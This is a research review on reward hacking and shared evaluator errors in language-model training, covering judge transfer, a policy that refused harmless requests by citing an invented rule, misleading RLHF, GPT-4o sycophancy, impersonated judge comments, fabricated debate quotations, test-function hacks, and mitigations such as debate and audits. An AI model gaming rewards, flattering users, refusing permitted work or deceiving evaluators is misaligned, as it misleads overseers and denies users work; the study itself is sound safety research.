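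The vote can't correct an answer the policy consistently gets wrong. On one dataset, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when at least 29 of the 32 agreed. A threshold of 20 rewarded too many wrong answers, and Qwen scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but a developer would need some labeled questions to know that.

Taking the vote only once, before training, also matters. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run on mathematics that kept taking new majority votes from the policy as it trained. The reward rose while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, because the policy had learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is still unsettled. A fixed vote succeeded in teaching a policy when to abstain, but it may not work for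 teaching a policy to reason.

A much stronger judge did better than either the vote or the panel. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge, and again no answer key, the policies scored 2.0 points higher on average than with their own vote. In six runs, they never refused to name a former state's capital that they had known.

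## Whether outputs that fool one evaluator fool others, including people

In Zhou's experiments, a policy trained against one judge also learned to fool judges from other model families. The more often errors carry over like this, the less a developer gains by adding evaluators, because a second evaluator will catch fewer of the errors the first one missed.

Wang uses a measure that allows for how lenient an evaluator was to begin with. Suppose an evaluator accepts a share $f$ of the policy's wrong answers before training and a share $g$ afterwards. The fooled fraction is

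$$h = \frac{g - f}{1 - f}.$$

The value of $h$ is 0 if training left the evaluator's false-positive rate unchanged, and 1 if the evaluator now accepts every wrong answer. To measure transfer to an evaluator that was not used in training, $g$ can be the share of the wrong answers that fooled the training judge that this evaluator also accepts.

The next table shows why the size of $h$ matters. A developer trains a policy against one evaluator, then filters its outputs, keeping only those that all the other evaluators accept. Each of the others accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and their errors are independent. Each entry gives the share of wrong answers that pass the filter, among those that fooled the training evaluator.

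| Fooled fraction of each other evaluator | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 21% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even moderate transfer is costly. At 0.4, three extra evaluators stop about as many errors as one would without transfer.

### Errors that partly fooled another judge

Wang collected wrong answers that had fooled three Qwen judges during training and tested them on a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Llama's fooled fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges. For answers that had fooled the weakest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one, which means that Llama accepted those answers from the larger policy less often than that policy's ordinary wrong answers.

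Llama accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's from the start. At those rates, a fooled fraction of 0.36 means that it accepted 65% or 71% of the answers that had fooled a Qwen judge, depending on the policy, and most of these failures would have happened without any transfer.

Some of the apparent transfer is also measurement error. The program that checked the answers sometimes marked a right answer wrong, for example when another number followed the result. Llama correctly accepted such answers, but they count as transfer. Among 50 late answers that seemed to have fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge, 2 were right for the smaller policy and 12 for the larger one.

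Wang's figures suggest that training against a weak judge and keeping the good ones for checking would be a worse choice than training against a good judge, even though errors found against the better judges carried over more. Late in training, the weakest judge accepted nearly all wrong answers, and Llama would have accepted a little under half of those. The best judge accepted only about half of the wrong answers. Even if its errors transferred at the top of the range, about 30% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 38% of the larger one's would have passed both it and Llama, compared with 47% and 45% for the weakest judge.

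A judge that is rarely fooled in a test like this may still be unsafe as a source of reward. When Wang trained policies against the Llama judge itself, the judge ended up accepting 91% of wrong answers from both policies.

### How deeply a policy can fool different judges

Transfer also depends on how good the other evaluators are. Wang measured each judge's quality before training by how often it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Better judges tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 pairs of policy and judge, the correlation between the judge's quality and the fooled fraction late in training was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang acknowledges that this interval is too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies.

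Size alone is a poor guide when judges come from different families. The next table compares three judges of similar size, each used to train the smaller policy.

| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one, before training | Fooled fraction late in training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.5% | 0.37 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.2% | 0.67 | 76% |
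| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 82.9% | 0.85 | 89% |

Fairly small differences in initial quality were associated with large differences in the outcome. The hardest judge to fool came from the policy's own family, so sharing a family with the policy was not the main weakness here. Within each of the three families, the larger judge was fooled less deeply than the smaller one.

The initial measure also doesn't fully predict how much a judge will be fooled. A small Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge were almost equally good at telling the larger policy's right answers from its wrong ones, but the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge more, with a late fooled fraction of 0.98 compared with 0.80 for the Llama judge.

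The judge's lead in capability over the policy might matter instead. Wang planned a comparison to test this, pairing the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. The judge's lead was greater in the pairing with the smaller policy, yet that policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. This favours the judge's own quality as the explanation, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations properly.

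The answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. Of the 220 that Wang examined, 127 first went wrong in the plan of the solution, 54 in a calculation and 28 in copying or interpreting a quantity. Calculation errors were no more common among answers that fooled weaker judges, so the types of error don't explain why answers that fooled the weakest judge so rarely fooled the others.

### A judge trained to reason like another judge

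Transfer was much stronger in a study of open-ended requests, which have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, initially by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results.

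Policies trained with non-reasoning judges overoptimized in the usual way. Most eventually earned the top score from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read the outputs of a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it was refusing harmless requests, although the scores alone would have led a developer to conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem. The outputs cited an invented rule forbidding the requests and included text praising the refusal. This pattern was consistent across the 100 examples the researchers inspected. The gold judge's instructions already warned against replies written to win a high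 score, and more specific warnings did not help.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a falling gold score revealed overoptimization, but here the gold score rose because the policy had also learned to fool the gold judge.

The next table suggests why the errors transferred. It shows agreement on ordinary replies, with 100 being perfect. The rubrics are grading criteria that the gold judge wrote for each request.

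| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies kept high scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not taught the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning, taught the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

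A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary replies did not predict whether policies trained against it would fool the gold judge. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement did not, while those trained against the judge with the lowest did. Learning the gold judge's reasoning made the difference, perhaps because a judge that scores in the same way makes the same mistakes on unusual replies. But learning the reasoning was not always enough. Gold scores eventually fell for policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge taught in the same way, and judges that learned from shorter reasoning also did worse.

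The gold judge would therefore have been a useful second evaluator alongside a non-reasoning judge, since it rejected much of what that judge overrated. It would have added little alongside a small judge that had learned to copy its reasoning. A panel of small judges that all learned from one large model would probably have the same weakness.

The outputs also fooled a judge that had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's replies with those of a baseline model. The table gives the benchmark's style-adjusted scores, where 50% means a tie with the baseline.

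| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy trained with a judge that scores single replies | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama policy trained with a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A model with 8 billion parameters thus scored almost as high as o3, the leading model in that comparison. The policy trained with the pairwise judge had learned to insert requirements that the user never stated but its own reply met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request and marked the other reply down for ignoring them.

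This is strong evidence that errors can transfer to an unfamiliar judge, even when the task and the form of judging change. But GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show that a judge from an unrelated developer would have failed. The two Qwen policies also scored differently on the benchmark, so the policy matters too. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts as a possible remedy. This may help, because work on adversarial training has found weak or no transfer between some reward models.

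### From automatic rewards to people

A person who asked for an essay would have noticed at once that the Llama policy refused to write it. The fluent wrong solutions in Wang's study could more easily deceive someone in a hurry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against an automatic reward makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

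They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems and was rewarded for passing the two easiest of the tests supplied with each problem.

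The researchers then recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program in Python. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which outputs came from a trained model.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Fooled fraction |
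|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 0.41 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 0.44 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models barely became more correct in any of the three settings. The share of wrong outputs accepted covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is calculated from these shares using Wang's scale. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

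The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since readers used the full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The imperfect rewards were therefore at least partly responsible for the increase.

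None of the people supplied rewards during these training runs, so the errors had to carry over from the automatic reward. The programming task shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, people checked a program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers chose a reward that imitated this habit. After training, some wrong programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

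The reward's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with a person's, and two people's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other. By this measure, a second person with the same habits would have added slightly less variety than the reward did. Someone who wrote harder tests or read the program line by line might have caught errors that both missed.

Wen and colleagues also tested a very different kind of evaluator: a probe, or small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than guessing at detecting the errors in this experiment.

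### What the missing text changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this study. Neither reward model received the story during policy training, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of each story, which, according to GPT-4o, was too short to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

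Under these conditions, a policy could raise its reward by arguing more persuasively but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In a rerun with the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text.

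The original researchers replied that limited information is part of a realistic test, because people often can't check a long document either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but a weaker one to withhold it from the policy. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The criticism weakens the claim about ordinary training more than the evidence for transfer. The study is no longer evidence that standard RLHF usually makes models more misleading, because a policy with enough information mostly learned to be right. But the people in the study had the story and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so arguments optimized to satisfy a reward model without the story also persuaded readers who had it, at least within three minutes.

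Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also did not rerun the programming task, in which about 35% of prompts were cut short and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

### A released model that most checks approved

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that passed most of the company's checks but proved too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

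OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

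An invented example shows how an additional evaluator can make a weighted average worse. Suppose the existing signals score a flattering reply one point below a plain one, and the new signal scores it two points above. If the new signal has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering reply's lead is

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1,$$

which is positive once $w$ exceeds one third. The existing signals still detect the flattery, but they no longer decide the result. Under the minimum rule they would have, provided that all the signals were on a common scale.

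Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the positive results, and it released the model because of the users' response.

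The user trial was not a fully independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become a training signal. If users tend to reward agreement, training would have made the model more agreeable, and the trial would have counted that as an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

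This case shows that a reward signal, a set of offline tests and a user trial can all favour the same flawed model. It can't show how much the new signal contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not report a version that differed only in that signal. It is also only weak evidence of transfer. The offline tests may have missed the sycophancy because they did not measure it, and adding a suitable test would fix that more easily than it would fix a shared error of judgment.

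The case became public because the release failed, so it doesn't show how often the same checks approve a model correctly. OpenAI has since said it will block releases because of testers' impressions even when the measurements look good. How well that works will depend on how often experienced testers also have vague doubts about good models, which the company has not reported.

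## Tested ways to reduce shared errors under training

The tests OpenAI required did not measure sycophancy, so adding more tests like them would not have caught it in GPT-4o. Adding similar evaluators to a reward ensemble also doesn't help once shared errors dominate, and neither a KL penalty nor a penalty on unfamiliar outputs corrects those errors. Researchers have therefore tried changing how evaluators judge outputs, what information they get, what they are trained on and how often a more reliable check corrects them.

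### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen judge in Zhou's experiments could solve 93% of the grade-school problems on its own, yet after training, it accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of a judge to accept a plausible solution when shown one. The remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if they match.

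This puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Let $a$ be the policy's wrong answer, $a^*$ the correct one and $S$ the judge's own. If $S$ doesn't depend on what the policy wrote, the judge accepts $a$ only when $S = a$, in which case the judge is wrong too. Therefore

$$P(S = a) \le P(S \ne a^*) = 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong. Zhou calls this the independence bound. At 93% accuracy it is 7%, however persuasive the policy's explanation may be.

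The table shows how the same judge treated wrong answers from a policy that had trained against it. The first and last rows cover the full test set, and the other two cover 128 problems.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the policy's answer | 90.6% |
| Scores it after an instruction to recompute the solution | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer first, with the policy's in view | 1.2% |
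| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% |

The value in the second row is far above the 7% ceiling, so the judge's supposed recomputation can't have been independent of the answer it was checking. Writing an answer first also helped a Llama judge, lowering its false-positive rate to 3.5%.

Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or word fragments). In a replication with a Gemma policy, the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on. The bound holds either way, but the table probably overstates the effect of the order of the steps alone.

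Zhou then used the blind solver's verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, the blind solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the scoring judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% in the same setup. With the Gemma policy, the blind solver accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. The policies did not become more accurate, but they had barely improved even with a perfect grader.

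A judge that solves each problem blind in effect produces an answer key with some wrong entries, as the policy's own vote did in Yue and Vance's study. A better explanation can't make the judge accept a wrong answer, so the policy would have to learn which wrong answers the judge gives. The policy had little chance to learn this in two short rounds of training. The judge also rejects every right answer that it can't find itself, so the policy gets no reward for solving problems beyond the judge's ability. Zhou's judge was much better at the task than the policies, which had to answer without reasoning.

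The method also can't catch a mistake that the judge and the policy both make. The four models in *LLMs as a Jury* were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they shared four errors on science questions, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all of them applied. An answer-first judge that applied the same conventions and rules of thumb would have accepted all four errors.

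Multiple-choice questions make it more likely that models will give the same wrong answer, because there are few wrong answers to choose from. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer picked the same option, which differed from the answer key. The key may be wrong on some of these.

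Code is harder still, because correct programs can look quite different, so there is no single answer to match. Zhou's judges picked the best of 16 programs, and the test measured the gap between the share of picks that the judge passed and the share that worked. When a judge with 8 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

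### Debate

Debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the policy. A second model, the critic, looks for flaws in the policy's answer and reports them to the judge, which then assesses specific objections instead of solving the whole problem.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started out solving slightly fewer problems than the judge but soon overtook it.

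The policy writes a solution as the solver and a short critique of a solution as the critic. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. Training updates the policy in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

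| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. After the peak, training without a critic kept raising the reward while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the verdicts remained informative for much longer. This stability matters more than two points of peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

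Solvers trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all solutions later. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with a critic still took shortcuts, but they did not learn to insert these comments.

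Slower training may explain part of the stability. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver faced less optimization pressure at any given step. The peak figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one. The statistical analysis also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is.

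#### Weakening the judge

The researchers then switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, hacking began sooner than with the normal judge. A single critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start than the normal judge's with a critique alone, but they deteriorated at a similar rate, and training reached almost the same accuracy. Adding the reply did not help the normal judge.

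The debates were not very honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capitals when it faced the weakened judge, which was easily swayed. The normal judge was harder to sway, though the critic still often quibbled over wording in those debates. The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

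The method needs limits on the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at length, won almost every debate and, according to a post about the work by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, caused accuracy to collapse. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with invalid objections.

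A critic also can't point out an error it doesn't notice. Here the critic and the solver were the same model, so the critic could share the solver's misconceptions about mathematics and miss the errors they caused. In a separate test, the model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on known answers, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. This suggests that the judge probably limited accuracy, at least partly. All the experiments used a single judge, so they don't show whether a critic can expose errors shared by a whole panel of judges.

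Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in numbered steps lowered accuracy. In early tests, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, so it seems the critic needs to adapt as the solver does.

### Training reward models on outputs that fool them

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors and train them away. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to search for replies that one reward model, the target, overrates. Without an answer key, the search needs some other sign that a reply is bad, and they used a low score from a second reward model. The search policy's reward is

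$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ the second model's and $T(x)$ the target's average score for ordinary replies to the prompt. Replies below the threshold always earn less.

Bukharin and colleagues put both models' scores on a common scale and tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. At $\lambda = 8$, a bad reply that the target scores at 2 and the second model at −2 gets a reward of 18. If both models score it at 2, the reward is −14. The search therefore avoids errors that the two models share. A later filter keeps only replies with unusually high disagreement, so it would remove most of the shared errors that the search still found. They acknowledge that the method can miss replies that all the reward models overrate.

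The search works very well for errors that the models don't share. For three leading reward models, the next table shows how often the target scored the search policy's reply above an ordinary one while the checker in the column heading scored it below.

| Target | Human checkers | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | Replies that repeat the prompt |
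| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long reply |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Replies without punctuation |

Llama 3 405B caught few of the bad replies that fooled the Llama-based reward model, although people caught most of them. The researchers note that such replies may also fool LLM judges, and here the judge and the reward model come from the same model family.

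Replies that fooled one reward model had weak or no success against the others. This is only somewhat encouraging for ensembles, because the search looked for replies that a second model rejected. When the target was Skywork or the larger Nemotron model, the second model was Llama-Nemotron, so the search was meant to find replies that failed against that model. The result shows that reward models have many separate weaknesses, but it is little evidence of how many they share.

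To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary reply ranked above one from the search. They then retrained the model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. In a test with a gold reward model, the peak score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was again stability. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the replies were too alike.

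To find shared errors, the search would need a second evaluator that doesn't share them. Bukharin and colleagues point out that researchers proposed early on to use people in that role and search for replies on which the reward model and human annotators disagree, but never implemented the idea. Asking people to score every reply in a reinforcement-learning run would be expensive. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead trains an auditor to recognize a hacker's outputs from the reward model's internal representations, and then suppresses the reward for outputs the auditor flags.

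### Auditing outputs that every evaluator approved

People can still review a small sample of outputs, either by hand or with exact checks. If they sample only outputs on which the evaluators disagree, they will miss the ones that every evaluator approved, however large the review budget. Random sampling gives every approved output a chance of review, including those with errors that nobody has thought to look for.

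If a share $f$ of the approved outputs are wrong, $n$ random checks find at least one error with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. In the earlier example of three evaluators with one shared weakness, about 4% of the unanimously approved answers are wrong if the policy is right 20% of the time and the evaluators accept every right answer. In that case, 72 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error. If one approved output in 1,000 were wrong, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. The checked outputs have to come from the current policy, because training can sharply raise a panel's false-positive rate, as it did in Zhou's experiments.

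*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) gives an example from evaluation rather than training. Two LLM judges checked whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistakes. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. They overturned 10 of the 100 agreed verdicts, each time because both judges had passed a sycophantic reply. Such errors probably occur in between 5% and 18% of all agreed cases, and reviewing only the disagreements would have found none of them. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share.

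#### Correcting the policy with random audits

An audit can also supply part of the training signal. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) first prove that wrongly accepted answers can't be detected even from the full record of training, just as a shared error can't be detected from evaluators' scores alone. If the verdicts are the same, training proceeds identically whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong, so an alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both cases.

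Their correction uses the errors that audits find. Let $g$ be the direction in which changing the policy's weights raises acceptance fastest, and let $p_e$ be the probability that the policy produces one of the errors found. Each update moves along $g + u$, where

$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_e.$$

The term $-\nabla p_e$ makes the known errors less likely. The matrix removes the part of that change that would alter how fast acceptance grows. So if the evaluator accepts all right answers and the audits cover all the errors, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to right answers.

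One test of auditing used a small language model that had to replace every digit in a sequence, with an evaluator that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right only for those two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised accuracy to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The task strongly favoured auditing because the audits were always right and the hint offered one obvious way to cheat, so a quarter of the answers would have contained plenty of examples.

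#### When random audits were not enough

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from random audits of programming answers. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, could pass the ordinary check by supplying its own test function, while the audit ran the full tests. At the start of the experiment, 24% of the policy's answers already used this hack. The policy generated 16 answers to each problem, and the audits covered about a third of those that passed the ordinary check.

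| Audit rule | Hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| No audits | 53% |
| Random single answers | 46% to 56% |
| All passing answers to randomly chosen problems | 36% to 52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | Near zero |

Simple arithmetic suggests why random audits failed. A successful hack earned 3.5, an ordinary wrong answer 0.5 and a hack caught by the audit −2.5. If audits catch a third of hacks, the average hack earns

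$$\tfrac{2}{3}(3.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) = 1.5,$$

which is still three times the reward for an ordinary wrong answer. With this penalty, random audits would have to cover more than half of the passing answers to remove the advantage. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so the exact threshold may differ.)

Auditing the problems with the fewest passing answers first works better because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If one answer in 16 passes, its normalized reward is 3.75, compared with 0.56 for each passing answer when 12 pass. Each check on a problem with few passes therefore removes much more of the incentive to hack. This rule also needed about half as many checks as random auditing, since fewer answers passed once hacking declined.

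The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of which answers to audit. In a single run where caught hacks earned the same 0.5 as other wrong answers, hacking stayed at 46% even though the audits went to the problems with the fewest passes. When every passing answer to a problem is a hack, that penalty makes all 16 rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from that problem while still earning rewards for hacks on others.

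Random audits worked when Li and colleagues scaled up each correction to make up for the groups they had not checked. Hacking fell below 2% in two runs and to 3.4% in the third. The method also cut hacking to about 2% or less in a second environment, built around arithmetic puzzles. But occasional large corrections make training noisier, and the policies in this environment ended up 8 to 12 points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the targeted rule.

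A developer might therefore use targeted audits to correct a known hack and keep some random audits to look for others. Once the policy has mastered a hack, most of its answers to problems where the hack works will pass, so audits of problems with few passes will tend to miss it. In Li and colleagues' runs with the weak penalty, over 80% of hacks eventually came from problems on which at least 12 of the 16 answers passed. The developer should also keep the results of random audits used for measurement out of the reward, or the policy will start to optimize against them too.

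Audits can have blind spots too. Li and colleagues assumed that the full tests were always right, and they warn that a policy would learn to exploit any errors in them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a large training run for AI agents in which the developers regularly audited records of the agents' work. An automated grader also set the reward to zero for every confirmed hack. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but that figure leaves out any hack the grader missed.
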